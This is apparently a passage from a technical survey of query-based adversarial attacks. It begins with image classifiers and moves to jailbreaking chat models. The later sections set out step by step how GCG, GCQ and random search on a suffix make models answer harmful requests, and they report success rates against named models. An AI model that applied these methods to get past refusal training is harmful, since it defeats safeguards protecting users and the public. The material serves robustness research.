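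1. **Start.** Choose k pixels at random. Set each of their three colour values to 0 or 1 at random, which gives eight possible colours, including black and white. Query the classifier.
2. **Swap.** Restore a share α of the changed pixels to their original colours. Choose the same number of untouched pixels and give each one a random colour out of the eight.
3. **Accept or reject.** Query again, and keep the swap only if the loss is lower than the best so far.
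4. **Repeat.** Continue until the label changes or the queries run out, lowering α according to a fixed schedule.

If k = 50 and α = 0.2, each proposal swaps 10 of the 50 pixels. Lowering α makes the changes finer, as smaller squares do in the Square Attack. The only parameter to set is the starting value of α.

A changed pixel keeps its colour until a swap removes it. If the attack has found a useful position but the wrong colour, it has to remove the pixel in one accepted step and choose it again later to change the colour. A proposal that picks 10 new pixels from about 50,000 has a 0.02% chance of including any particular one, so the search will usually replace a badly coloured pixel with a different pixel.

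Limits on the number of changed pixels are hard for gradient methods to handle. The average of two pictures with 50 changed pixels each can have 100 changed pixels, so an attack can't move smoothly from one permitted picture to another. Random search only needs proposals that respect the limit, and it can make them by restoring some changed pixels and changing the same number of others.

Croce and colleagues tested the attack on 500 ImageNet photographs with k = 50. The table gives the robust accuracy that each attack left:

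| Attack | Access | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | scores, 10,000 queries | 1.8% | 4.2% |
| PGD₀ (PGD adapted to the l0 limit) | gradient | 13.0% | 18.8% |
| CornerSearch | scores, 600,000 queries | 18.0% | 28.0% |
| PGD₀ with estimated gradients | scores, 10,000 queries | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| JSMA-CE | gradient | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| ADMM | scores, 10,000 queries | 69.7% | 71.0% |

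Sparse-RS beat the gradient attacks without using gradients. With k = 150 on VGG-16, it succeeded on every correctly classified image and needed 171 queries on average, with a median of 25. CornerSearch was run on only 100 images because it is so slow.

Sparse-RS had a smaller lead over white-box attacks when the limit applied to single colour values instead of whole pixels. When attacks on ResNet-50 could change 50 values per image, Sparse-RS left 11.2% robust accuracy and PDPGD, the best white-box attack, left 12.8%, a difference of eight photographs.

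Sparse-RS also showed that some robustness claims were inflated. ABS and Binary ABS are MNIST classifiers that run 50 steps of gradient descent, with 1,000 repetitions, for every prediction. Computing a gradient through this process takes too much computation, so their developers had used only black-box attacks. In the developers' own test, where an attack could change 12 pixels, robust accuracy was 69% for ABS and 77% for Binary ABS. Sparse-RS reduced these figures to 45% and 49% on 100 digits, using five runs of 10,000 queries each.

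The same loop works when the changed pixels must form a prescribed shape. In a patch attack, they form one block, so a proposal can move the block and alter its contents. In a frame attack, they form a border around the picture, so the search changes only their colours. Croce and colleagues report very high success rates for patches of 20 × 20 pixels and frames 2 pixels wide, which cover 0.8% and 3.5% of a 224-pixel picture.

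### STROKE: many thin rectangles

Gupta and colleagues replaced the single patch with many thin rectangles, or strokes, each with its own position, angle and colour. Their attack, STROKE, first adds strokes one at a time. For each new stroke, it tries 25 random candidates and keeps the best, even if the image scored better without it. Ordinary random search would reject a stroke that worsened the score.

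Once the strokes cover enough of the image, STROKE starts refining them. It removes one stroke, reapplies the others, and tries 25 replacements, keeping a replacement only if it improves on the current image. At the 2% setting, about 21 strokes of 24 × 2 pixels reach the required coverage if none overlap, so the adding phase uses about 525 queries if the attack does not succeed before the phase ends.

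Refinement helps most when the attack can cover only a small part of the image. With strokes of 18 × 2 pixels on ResNet-50, refinement raised the success rate from 64.0% to 84.6% at the 1% setting and from 95.6% to 99.4% at the 2% setting.

Gupta and colleagues reran two competing attacks on the same images and hardware. One was Patch-RS, the patch version of Sparse-RS, and the other was IMPACT, which evolves several irregular patches. These are the results on ResNet-50 at the 2% setting, with failures counted as 10,000 queries:

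| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 0.22 |
| IMPACT | 95.8% | 839 | 22.53 |
| Patch-RS | 92.4% | 1,557 | 0.77 |

STROKE and IMPACT need similar numbers of queries, so STROKE's big advantage is speed. The comparison also slightly favours STROKE because its 2% limit applies to the average coverage across the batch rather than to each image, so the hardest images may get the largest budgets. STROKE stops adding strokes when this average, which includes images it has already attacked successfully, reaches 2%. If half the images succeed with 0.5% coverage, the other half can reach 3.5% before refinement begins, unless they hit the limit on the number of strokes first.

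The results for different shapes on ResNet-50 are hard to reconcile. Strokes of 18 × 2 pixels succeeded on 99.4% of images with 798 queries on average, while squares of 6 × 6 pixels, which have the same area, succeeded on 93.0% with 1,485. Circles of about the same area succeeded on 96.8% with 742. The gap between strokes and squares would suggest that long shapes work better than compact ones, but circles are also compact and needed the fewest queries. The twofold difference in queries between circles and squares is surprising because a small circle and a small square cover nearly the same pixels.

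Neither result contradicts the Square Attack's argument for using squares. STROKE paints over the photograph completely, whereas a square in the l∞ attack adds only a slight tint and can be 50 pixels wide.

The attacks work less well when the altered pictures are photographed. When Gupta and colleagues photographed STROKE's pictures with a phone from 20 cm away, the success rate fell from 99% to 46%. IMPACT's fell from 85% to 52%, leaving it slightly ahead of STROKE.

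### Committing to one wrong class

Most of these attacks change how the search draws its proposals. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, instead changed the objective partway through the attack. They noticed that an untargeted attack can waste queries if its objective only lowers the score of the correct class. In what they call class drift, the lost probability may go to one wrong class after one step and to a different one after the next, so no wrong class comes close to becoming the top prediction.

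Opportunistic Target Selection (OTS) runs the untargeted attack for a few steps, picks the wrong class that then has the highest probability, and targets it for the rest of the attack. In the cat example from the opening section, an attack that only lowers the cat's probability favors change B, which raises only the fox's probability. Once OTS targets the dog, the attack favors change A, which raises the dog's probability.

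Tariolle and Yger tested OTS with the Square Attack on ResNet-50, using ε = 8/255 in l∞ and a limit of 15,000 queries. They ran the attack with two losses, the usual margin loss and a cross-entropy loss that depends only on the probability of the correct class:

| Version | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 85.0% | 2,601 | 335 |
| Cross-entropy with OTS | 98.0% | 1,791 | 756 |
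| Margin loss | 98.7% | 1,453 | 366 |
| Margin loss with OTS | 98.7% | 1,583 | 396 |

OTS repairs most of the damage that cross-entropy does, and adds nothing to the margin loss, which already follows the strongest wrong class at every step. (A success rate of 98.7% can't come from one run on each of 100 images, so the margin-loss runs may have covered a different set.)

The median rises under cross-entropy even though the mean falls. Tariolle and Yger attribute the rise to the difficult images that OTS adds to the successes. But 13 more successes in 100 move the median by only six or seven places in the ranking, so committing to a class may also slow the attack on easier images.

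The choice of target class is important. With a 10,000-query limit, the cross-entropy attack succeeded on 81% of images by itself, on 94% with OTS, and on only 53% when aimed at a random wrong class. It succeeded on 96% when aimed from the start at the class the model ranked second for the original photograph. The exploration phase therefore seems to contribute little. Differences of two or three points amount to only two or three images.

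OTS didn't help against two networks trained to resist attacks. For most images, the attack on the robust ResNet-50 either succeeded within 100 queries or failed completely, which left few cases where a better direction could help.

Tariolle and Yger argue that the margin loss can't simply replace OTS, because it needs the logits at every step. An attacker who sees all the probabilities can still calculate it, though. The softmax denominator cancels out, so

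log P(y) − log P(k) = f_y − f_k.

The simplest solution for the Square Attack is to keep the margin loss. OTS is more useful for attacks that track a single probability, such as SimBA. OTS raised SimBA's success rate on ResNet-50 from 43% to 70%.

### Learning what to propose

Yatsura, Metzen and Hein replaced the Square Attack's fixed schedule with a learned controller that adjusts the proposals during the attack. They trained the controller on a CIFAR-10 network whose gradients they could compute, then used it to attack other networks using only their output scores. The controller improved the attack's results by up to 20%, depending on the network and the query limit. It plays a similar role to the step-size rule that Schumer and Steiglitz designed by hand in 1968.

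Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, learned a new proposal distribution for each image. Their attack, RIBA, keeps a mean and a spread for each of the 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 colour perturbation. It draws a perturbation from this distribution, enlarges it to the size of the image, and queries the classifier. RIBA trains a very small neural network, the critic, on all the results so far to predict the score of any perturbation. It then adjusts the distribution towards perturbations for which the critic predicts a high score.

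Random search discards rejected proposals, but RIBA trains on them as well as on successful ones. It stores each rejected proposal with its score so that it can train on it again. After every query, it updates the critic 40 times and the distribution 120 times without further queries to the classifier. The extra computation is worthwhile if queries are expensive, as they can be with an online service, but it is a greater drawback for developers who run the classifier themselves.

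On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, RIBA and the Square Attack both fooled a ResNet-18 on every image. RIBA needed 107 queries on average and the Square Attack 147. The results on ImageNet, with ε = 0.05 and 1,000 images per network, were less clear:

| Attack | Inception v3: success | Average | Median | ViT-B/16: success | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
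| RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 | 100% | 311 | 79 |
| SimBA | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 | 80.4% | 1,154 | 690 |

Krone and colleagues argue that RIBA is better than the Square Attack on difficult images. On the hardest 5% for Inception v3, RIBA averaged 2,069 queries, compared with 2,779 for the Square Attack. However, their averages cover only successful attacks, and RIBA failed on eight images while the Square Attack failed on four. If the figures for the hardest images also exclude failures, counting each failure as 10,000 queries raises the averages to about 3,200 for RIBA and 3,300 for the Square Attack, which removes most of RIBA's advantage.

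RIBA can also test several perturbations at once. With eight per batch on CIFAR-10, it needed 24 batches on average instead of 107 single queries, although total queries rose to about 190. An attacker could also send STROKE's 25 candidates for a new stroke together, since they don't depend on one another, although Krone and colleagues call this property unique to RIBA.

### Do stripes and squares need convolution?

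Andriushchenko and colleagues justified their squares partly by how convolutional filters work, and chose the striped starting pattern because convolutional networks are sensitive to it. ViT-B/16, the vision transformer in the table above, cuts the picture into separate 16 × 16 pixel patches instead of sliding small filters across it. It converts each patch into a list of numbers and combines information from all the patches in every layer.

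The Square Attack still fooled ViT-B/16 on 99.9% of images, and it needed slightly fewer queries on average than on Inception v3. But its median was more than three times as high, at 102 queries compared with 31. Krone and colleagues conclude that the attack's starting pattern is inefficient on transformers.

This fits the earlier ablation on ResNet-50, where replacing the stripes with random noise more than doubled the median number of queries but raised the average by only a quarter. If the stripes do little on a transformer and the squares still work, easy images should take more queries while the average changes less. But the ResNet-50 median without stripes was only 26, so losing their benefit may not explain a median of 102. Inception v3 and ViT-B/16 also differ in accuracy and image size. A fairer test would attack ViT-B/16 twice, starting once from stripes and once from noise, but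 Krone and colleagues didn't do this.

The squares' success is informative because the argument from filters hardly applies here. That argument favours squares because they cover many complete filter windows, and the nearest equivalent in ViT-B/16 is a complete patch on its fixed 16-pixel grid. Under the original ImageNet schedule, the squares are 18 pixels wide from query 200 to query 1,000. A square of that size contains a complete patch in only 3 of 16 horizontal positions and 3 of 16 vertical ones, or about 3.5% of the time. After query 1,000, the squares are at most 13 pixels wide, which is too small to contain a patch.

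Half the successful attacks on ViT-B/16 finished by query 102, when the squares were still large, so the window argument may partly apply early on. The later squares more likely work because neighbouring pixels have similar gradients, which doesn't depend on filter size.

Other tests also suggest that transformers have no special protection against local changes. Tariolle and Yger found that the Square Attack, with the weaker cross-entropy loss and ε = 8/255, fooled ViT-B/16 on all 100 images and ResNet-50 on 81. Gupta and colleagues got success rates of 95.2% to 99.8% with STROKE on three transformers at the 2% setting.

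### Does using the whole budget make the change visible?

The Square Attack stops at the first adversarial example it finds, which usually changes the image by almost the maximum amount allowed. A smaller change might also have fooled the classifier, so people may notice the attack more easily than necessary. Attacks that try to minimise the change avoid this problem, but they must keep searching after their first success.

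*Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (Xu, 2026) introduces a method of this kind, GS-PowerHP. It estimates a gradient from random samples around the current perturbation, giving far more weight to samples with good scores, and gradually draws the samples closer together. The objective penalizes the size of the perturbation. Xu reports the Square Attack separately from the main comparison because that attack has a different objective and stopping rule.

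On ImageNet, GS-PowerHP succeeded on 78 of 100 images, and its perturbations had an average l2 length of 35.8. Xu scales pixel values from −1 to 1, which doubles every length compared with the 0-to-1 scale that Andriushchenko and colleagues use. On their scale, the average is about 18. Here are the same conversions for other methods in the comparison, next to the longest perturbation that the Square Attack could produce on a picture of the same size:

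| Attack | l2 length on the 0-to-1 scale |
|---|---|
| Square Attack, l2 budget of 5 | at most 5 |
| Square Attack, l∞ budget of 4/255 | at most 6 |
| Square Attack, l∞ budget of 8/255 | at most 12 |
| ZOSLGHd | 14 |
| GS-PowerHP | 18 |
| Square Attack, l∞ budget of 0.05 | at most 19 |
| ZO-AdaMM | 52 |

Even with its largest budget, the Square Attack changes the picture about as much as GS-PowerHP does. The comparison is unfair because Xu's attacks had to produce the class that the classifier considered least likely, which is much harder than producing any wrong label. GS-PowerHP also needed about 14,000 queries on average to reach its smallest successful perturbation (1,389 updates with 10 samples each). Still, an attack that penalises the size of its changes doesn't necessarily make smaller ones than an attack that uses all of a modest budget.

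The l2 length is also only a rough guide to what people notice. Sparse-RS changes very few pixels, but turns them black, white or a bright colour. Croce and colleagues accept that these changes are visible but argue that they leave the picture's content intact.

A smaller ε makes the Square Attack's changes less visible but requires more queries. With ε = 0.05, the original attack on ResNet-50 needed 73 queries on average. With ε = 8/255 (about 0.031), Tariolle and Yger's margin-loss version needed 1,453 and still succeeded on 98.7% of images. The images and query limits differed, so the smaller ε may not account for the whole increase.

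## From pixels to tokens: random search with a target token (2023-2024)

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In 2023, researchers began to test this training automatically by searching for added text that makes a model answer anyway. Random search needs only small changes for this task, but the Square Attack's proposals don't carry over because they rely on properties of pixels that tokens lack.

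### No small steps and no norm ball

Unlike a pixel value, a token can't change by a small amount. Its ID number is just its place in a list, so token 5,001 is no closer in meaning to token 5,000 than token 20,000 is. Under an l∞ budget, only two changes to a pixel value are worth trying, +ε and −ε, whereas a token may have 32,000 possible settings with no extremes among them.

The norm budget has no direct replacement either. Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* that earlier text attacks started from a clean example and limited how far the attacker could alter it, for instance by misspelling or paraphrasing. A prompt written from scratch has no clean original, so they restricted which tokens the attacker could use. A suffix attack leaves the prompt unchanged and limits the number of tokens added after it.

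Maus and colleagues adapted the Square Attack to text by searching in a continuous space. Language models represent each token as an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. The attack randomly changes about a tenth of these numbers, replaces each altered embedding with the nearest embedding of a real token, and runs the model on the resulting text. It tries several candidates per round and keeps the best one if it improves on the current text. With four tokens of 768 numbers each, the search has 3,072 dimensions, the same as the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. In one test, they searched for words that make an image generator draw dogs when the rest of the prompt asks for a mountain.

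Rounding to the nearest token creates the staircase problem described earlier for masked gradients. A small change in the embedding usually rounds back to the same token, so the text and its score don't change. The attacks described next choose tokens directly.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

The standard white-box method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced. Its target is a whole opening phrase y₁, …, y_m, in which the model agrees to the request and repeats it. For a prompt x and a suffix s, the loss is

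L(s) = −Σ log p(y_i | x, s, y₁, …, y_{i−1}),

the negative log-probability of the phrase. Checking every possible replacement would take too many runs of the model, so GCG uses the gradient to draw up a shortlist.

Tokens are discrete, so it isn't obvious what a gradient would measure. *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on finding inputs that activate chosen parts of a model, describes the usual solution, which is to represent a token as a list with one entry per vocabulary item, 1 for the token itself and 0 for the rest. Multiplying this list by the embedding table picks out the token's row, and multiplication has a gradient, unlike a table look-up. The gradient estimates how the loss would change if each token in the vocabulary were substituted.

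Each GCG step works as follows:

1. Compute this gradient for every position in the suffix.
2. List the 256 most promising replacements at each position.
3. Draw 512 single-token replacements at random from the lists.
4. Run the model on each of the 512 altered suffixes and compute the true loss.
5. Adopt the suffix with the lowest loss.

The estimate applies a linear approximation to a whole-token swap, so it can be badly wrong. GCG still works because it uses the gradient only to select candidates, then chooses among them by their true loss. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) relies on the same fact to replace the computed gradient with a predicted one.

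Even this gradient method relies heavily on chance. With 20 suffix tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, a suffix has about 640,000 one-token neighbours. The lists contain 5,120 of them, or 0.8%, and each step tests about a tenth of those, drawn at random. Over the 500 steps that Zou and colleagues used, this comes to 256,000 loss evaluations. An older method, AutoPrompt, picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there. With the same number of evaluations, it produced only 25% of a set of exact target strings on Vicuna-7B, compared with 88% for GCG.

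Random search rejects any change that raises the loss, but GCG as published has no such test. At each step, it adopts the best of the 512 candidates even if the current suffix was better, so the loss can rise.

### How much the gradient is worth

In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) observed that only making the shortlist requires access to the model's weights. Their attack, Greedy Coordinate Query (GCQ), makes it with a second model that runs on the attacker's own computer. In each round of their test on GPT-3.5, GCQ made 8,192 random one-token changes to the best suffix so far, scored them all on the local model, and sent only the best 32 to the target.

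GCQ stores the 128 best suffixes it hasn't yet explored, whereas random search stores only one. It does this mainly to reduce cost. The loss is a sum of nonnegative terms, one per target token, so the running total never decreases. Once a candidate's running total exceeds the loss of the worst stored suffix, the attack can stop scoring that candidate. This lowered the total cost by about 30%.

Hayase and colleagues also built a version that uses neither a gradient nor a local model. It tries one random replacement at each position, finds the position where the loss fell most, and tries more random replacements there. On Vicuna-7B, it needed about 30% fewer loss queries than the original GCG. Choosing positions the same way in GCG, while keeping its gradient, roughly halved the number of queries GCG needed. Together, these results suggest that the gradient saves only about a third of the queries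 once the attack picks its positions well. Hayase and colleagues describe the gradient as a rather weak signal.

Attacks on language models face a problem that image attacks do not, because the target may split the attack text into different tokens from those the search found. For example, a search may find the neighbouring tokens "abc" and "def", while the target's tokenizer always splits "abcdef" into "abcd" and "ef". Hayase and colleagues therefore converted every candidate to text and back to tokens before scoring it, and saw no drop in attack success.

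### Random search on a suffix

Maksym Andriushchenko, the first author of the Square Attack paper, described a simpler method in a 2023 note on attacking GPT-4 by random search. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, developed it into a full attack. It uses one target token t, often a word of agreement such as "Sure", and looks for the suffix s that solves

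maximise log p(t | x, s) over all s of L tokens,

where x is the prompt, which stays fixed during the search. They wrote this prompt by hand and sometimes adapted it to the model, so the suffix is only part of the attack. With L = 25, the search runs as follows:

1. **Start.** Append an initial suffix to the prompt, query the model, and record the log-probability of t as the first token of the answer.
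2. **Propose.** Choose a random place in the suffix and replace a few neighbouring tokens with random ones.
3. **Query.** Read the new log-probability of t.
4. **Accept or reject.** Keep the change if the log-probability rose, and otherwise restore the old tokens.
5. **Repeat.** Continue for up to 10,000 iterations.

The fourth step makes this random search. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) used a baseline without that step, called RandomToken, on tasks such as spam detection. RandomToken redraws all ten suffix tokens in every iteration and checks whether the model gives a wrong answer. It doesn't use the results of failed attempts, so it is pure random search in the sense of Devroye and Krzyzak.

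Here is a harmless example with invented numbers. A prompt contains a negative film review and asks the model whether the review is positive, Yes or No. The search may change only an eight-token suffix, two neighbouring tokens at a time, and the target token is "Yes":

| Proposal | Positions redrawn | p(Yes) | log p(Yes) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.05 | −3.00 | – |
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 0.03 | −3.51 | discard |
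| 2 | 5 and 6 | 0.12 | −2.12 | keep |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 0.11 | −2.21 | discard |
| 4 | 3 and 4 | 0.31 | −1.17 | keep |
| 5 | 7 and 8 | 0.58 | −0.54 | keep |

The third proposal beats the starting suffix but not the second proposal, so the search discards it. After the fifth, "Yes" has more than half the probability, so it must be the most likely first token. The review hasn't changed, but the model now gives the wrong answer. A real search would normally need far more than six queries.

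### The two attacks side by side

| Part | Square Attack (l∞) | Random search on a suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Search region | All valid images within ε of the original | All sequences of 25 tokens after a fixed prompt |
| Local block | A square of pixels, with one sign per colour channel | A few neighbouring tokens, replaced at random |
| Objective | Lower the margin loss | Raise the log-probability of t |
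| Initialisation | Random vertical stripes | A given suffix, or one that worked on an easier request |
| Acceptance | Keep if the loss falls | Keep if the log-probability rises |
| Stopping | First wrong label, or the query limit | The iteration limit, or an answer that counts as a success |

The closest match is the targeted version of the Square Attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues used cross-entropy for targeted attacks on images in 2019, and log p(t) is cross-entropy with the sign reversed.

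The starting point matters more in text than in images. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion reuse a successful suffix as the starting point, a method they call self-transfer. Hayase and colleagues started their search from text designed to make the target likely, and for 28% of the targets that text was enough without any search. When they reran the attack on the first 20 targets from random tokens, it succeeded on only two. They note that in image attacks, a different random start usually changes the success rate by just a few percentage points.

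The resemblance is weakest in the use of a local block. The case for squares rests on convolutional filters and the similar gradients of neighbouring pixels, and neither applies to a suffix. A language model's attention layers can combine any token with any earlier one, however distant. Neighbouring tokens form phrases, but nothing suggests that they should all change in the same way, and a change of token has no sign, unlike a change in a pixel's value.

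A more serious loss is that a token replacement has no opposite. In an image, if adding a small change hurts the attack, subtracting it usually helps, so about half of all small proposals succeed. But if switching a token to "lamp" makes the target token less likely, this doesn't show which other tokens would make it more likely, and the share of helpful proposals could be far below one half.

Replacing several tokens together can make this worse. If 5% of replacements help at each of two positions, independent draws help at both in only 0.25% of proposals, and a harmful replacement may cancel a helpful one. But replacing a block can find pairs of tokens that help only together, which changing one token at a time would miss. Blocks are therefore much harder to justify than squares. The search in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* (Rando and Vaiter, 2026) changed one token at a time, in a fixed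 order of positions, and still worked on most of its targets.

### How 10,000 queries can be enough

With a vocabulary of 32,000, a suffix of 25 tokens has 32,000²⁵ possible values, or about 10¹¹³. Changing one token can produce 25 × 31,999 other suffixes, or about 800,000. A search with 10,000 queries can test at most 1.25% of these, even if it never accepts a step or repeats a proposal. If it replaces two adjacent tokens at once, there are about 25 billion options, and it can test less than one in two million.

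The difficulty of the search depends on the share of neighbours that improve the objective, and little on the total number of suffixes. The l∞ box around an Inception-v3 image has roughly 10^80,737 corners, yet the Square Attack often needed only a few dozen queries there.

Suppose first that each position had only one correct token. The problem would then be like the switch panel from the opening section, but with 25 dials of 32,000 settings each instead of 20 switches. Even if a meter always showed how many dials were right, random search would need about 32,000 queries to set the first dial correctly and about 3 million to set all 25. It would probably not set any of them correctly in 10,000 queries.

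So if the search works within its limit, good suffixes can't depend on particular tokens. If reaching one takes 100 accepted steps, one proposal in 100 must help on average. For single-token changes, that means about 8,000 of the 800,000 neighbours, or 320 different tokens per position. Many tokens must be roughly interchangeable, and improvements must remain fairly common as the log-probability rises. Small improvements must also show up in the score.

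The experiments are consistent with good replacements being common. If they were rare, the gradient-free version of Hayase and colleagues' attack could hardly have beaten GCG. Rando and Vaiter tested whether a sequence of meaningless tokens could produce a chosen opening without any prompt. They needed 100 tokens and allowed 100,000 evaluations, or 1,000 random draws per position, about 3% of a 32,000-token vocabulary. They conclude that such sequences are easy to find, though harder than a suffix for a meaningful prompt, so the prompt evidently helps to produce the opening.

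An attacker can also raise the share of good neighbours by drawing from fewer tokens. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion did this in a related task, finding a secret string that someone had trained a model to react to. They made the search feasible by limiting it to a much smaller pool than the full vocabulary of 32,001 tokens. If a pool of 1,000 tokens still contained all the useful ones, each proposal would be 32 times as likely to help. But a poorly chosen pool could exclude tokens that the attack needs.

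A longer suffix offers more possible solutions but doesn't always make the search easier. In 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that random search did worse when they lengthened the suffix. Hayase and colleagues found the opposite with long target strings. Their attack failed on 39 targets of more than 20 tokens, then succeeded on all 39 when they doubled the adversarial text from 20 tokens to 40 and raised the budget. The difference probably comes from the targets, since a suffix has to supply much more information to produce a long exact string than to change one token.

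### The first token as a proxy

In the film example, "Yes" is the whole answer, so raising its probability is the same as making the attack succeed. With a longer answer, the search can reach its target token without the attack succeeding. If the prompt also asks for a reason, the model might begin with "Yes" and continue, "this is a review, but a negative one", so the answer is still right.

Zou and colleagues chose an agreeing opening because a model that has begun to agree tends to continue that way. They also warned that, in attacks limited to text, a target of only one token may produce a suffix that overrides the request. An instruction to forget the question and tell a joke makes "Sure" very likely, but the model then tells a joke. They therefore made their target phrase repeat the request. Andriushchenko and colleagues also found that their longer suffixes sometimes produced the right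 first token and then an answer on another subject. Rando and Vaiter note that a model can also produce the complete target opening and then refuse.

The relationship between the proxy and the real goal is

P(success) = p(t) · P(success | t) + (1 − p(t)) · P(success | another opening).

Random search measures only p(t), although the suffix also affects the other terms. Suppose the attack cannot succeed without t. With suffix A, t has a probability of 0.9, and 20% of the answers that follow it are what the attacker wants. With suffix B, t has a probability of 0.5, and 80% of the answers that follow it are what the attacker wants. B succeeds 40% of the time and A only 18%, but the search selects A because its p(t) is higher.

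Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, call such an objective inconsistent, because improving it doesn't necessarily make the attack stronger, and even a perfect optimiser could end with a failed attack. In one example, GCG raised the probability of the target opening above 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, but the model then completed the answer harmlessly. Image attacks that use the margin loss don't have this problem, because that loss is negative exactly when the predicted label is wrong.

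An alternative objective scores whole answers instead of a fixed opening. At each step, the attack collects up to four answers, and a second model judges how harmful each one is. The attack then makes the answers that are more harmful than average more likely and the less harmful ones less likely. With this objective, GCG succeeded on half of its attempts against a defence that it had almost never beaten with a fixed opening, so a failed search for a target token is weak evidence that a model is safe.

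Scoring whole answers takes more computation, because the model has to generate up to 128 tokens per answer during the search, while log p(t) is a single number read at one position. It may also give random search no way to tell which suffixes are better at the start, because if the model refuses every time, the judge gives each new suffix the same low score. Even while the model keeps refusing, log p(t) can still rise from −12 to −11, which is enough for the search to accept a change.

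## What random search achieved on language models

In 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues got most of the chat models they attacked to answer all 50 harmful requests in their test. Their attack combined a hand-written prompt with random search on a suffix, and for some models the search started from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request. The share of successes due to the search ranged from all on one model to none on another.

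The paper appeared at ICLR 2025 and tested models from 2023 and 2024. The requests came from AdvBench, a collection that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. Each search could restart up to ten times, though one run was usually enough. The prompt could vary by model but was the same for every request to a given model.

With 50 requests, each success changes the measured success rate by 2 percentage points, and even a perfect score is a rough estimate of the true rate. An attack with a true success rate of 94% would succeed on all 50 about one time in 22.

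### Prompt, search and starting point

This table gives the success rates according to GPT-4. A dash means that the paper reports no figure for that combination.

| Model | Prompt alone | Prompt and search | Prompt, search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-2-13B and 70B | 0% | – | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
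| Mistral-7B | 70% | 100% | – |
| Phi-3-Mini | 90% | 100% | – |
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 100% | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | – | 96% |
| GPT-4o, custom prompt | 72% | – | 100% |
| R2D2, main prompt | 8% | – | 12% |
| R2D2, second prompt | 90% | 100% | – |

On Llama-3-8B, the prompt succeeded on none of the 50 requests without the search. On Llama-2-7B, the search raised the success rate to 50%, and the better starting suffix raised it to 100%. (The paper's text gives 48% instead of 50%, a difference of one request.) The search had little or no room to improve the results on the other three models, because the prompt alone succeeded on 49 of the 50 requests with Vicuna-13B and on all 50 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Nemotron-4-340B.

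Every search in the paper started with a hand-written prompt, so the table shows what search adds to a prompt and can't show what it would achieve without one. The prompt also affects how much search can add. A prompt's success rate doesn't show whether search will work, because a refusal doesn't show how close the model came to answering, much as a label doesn't show an image classifier's scores. The main prompt scored 0% on Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-4o. Search raised the rate to 100% on Llama-3-8B and 50% on Llama-2-7B but barely changed it on GPT-4o, so Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote a custom prompt for that model.

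The prompt mattered most on R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG. With the main prompt, search and self-transfer together gained only two requests. Andriushchenko and colleagues reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse one structure, a request followed by a suffix, so they switched to a prompt with a different structure. The new prompt gained 41 requests before any search, and search gained the last five. This prompt was no stronger in general, and scored 0% on Llama-2-7B. R2D2's weakness resembled that of Madry and colleagues' MNIST network, which resisted the l∞ changes used in its training but not l2 changes.

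Comparisons with earlier attacks are difficult because both the prompts and the search methods differ. In an earlier evaluation, GCG had a 54% success rate on Llama-2-7B without this prompt, close to the 50% for the prompt combined with random search. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) argue in *TROPT* that the whole field has this problem, because researchers report improvements on different models, with different settings and added tricks, which leaves the strength of the optimiser itself unclear. Their software lets researchers change one component at a time, and they used it to compare 14 optimisers with equal computation.

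(The paper also reports high success rates on Anthropic's Claude models, which returned no log-probabilities, using methods that didn't search on those models.)

### Why an easier case is a good starting point

Self-transfer doubled the success rate on Llama-2-7B. On Llama-3-8B, the search already succeeded every time without it, so self-transfer could only reduce the number of queries. With self-transfer, most requests took fewer than 200 iterations and under a tenth needed 4,000. On one A100 graphics processor, 200 iterations on Llama-3-8B take about one minute and 4,000 take about 21 minutes.

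The switch panel from the opening section shows how a good start helps. Suppose a lamp comes on once any 15 of the 20 switches are right. A search that starts with every switch wrong needs about 26 queries on average. A search that starts from the solution to a similar panel needs only about 9 if that solution gets 12 switches right. If it gets 15 right, one query is enough to confirm that it works.

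Self-transfer only helps if the two problems have something in common. Part of a suffix's effect may be specific to one request, but part may make the model more likely to agree to any request. A new search can then keep the general part and adjust the rest. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that a suffix from one request often worked on others unchanged, or at least gave the search a good start. Suffixes also carried over to some extent between Llama-2 models of different sizes, but repeating the procedure for each size worked best. Self-transfer didn't help with R2D2.

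A good start can also raise the success rate by letting a search that would have needed 15,000 queries finish within a limit of 10,000. It may also keep the search from getting stuck where no small change helps.

The queries used on the easier request count toward the total, but they are spread over the later requests. If the first search takes 5,000 queries and the other 49 take 200 each, the average is 296. An attacker with only one request could not spread out the queries from the first search. The Square Attack needs no queries to find its stripes, since they are random and the same method generates them for every image.

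### Longer suffixes did worse

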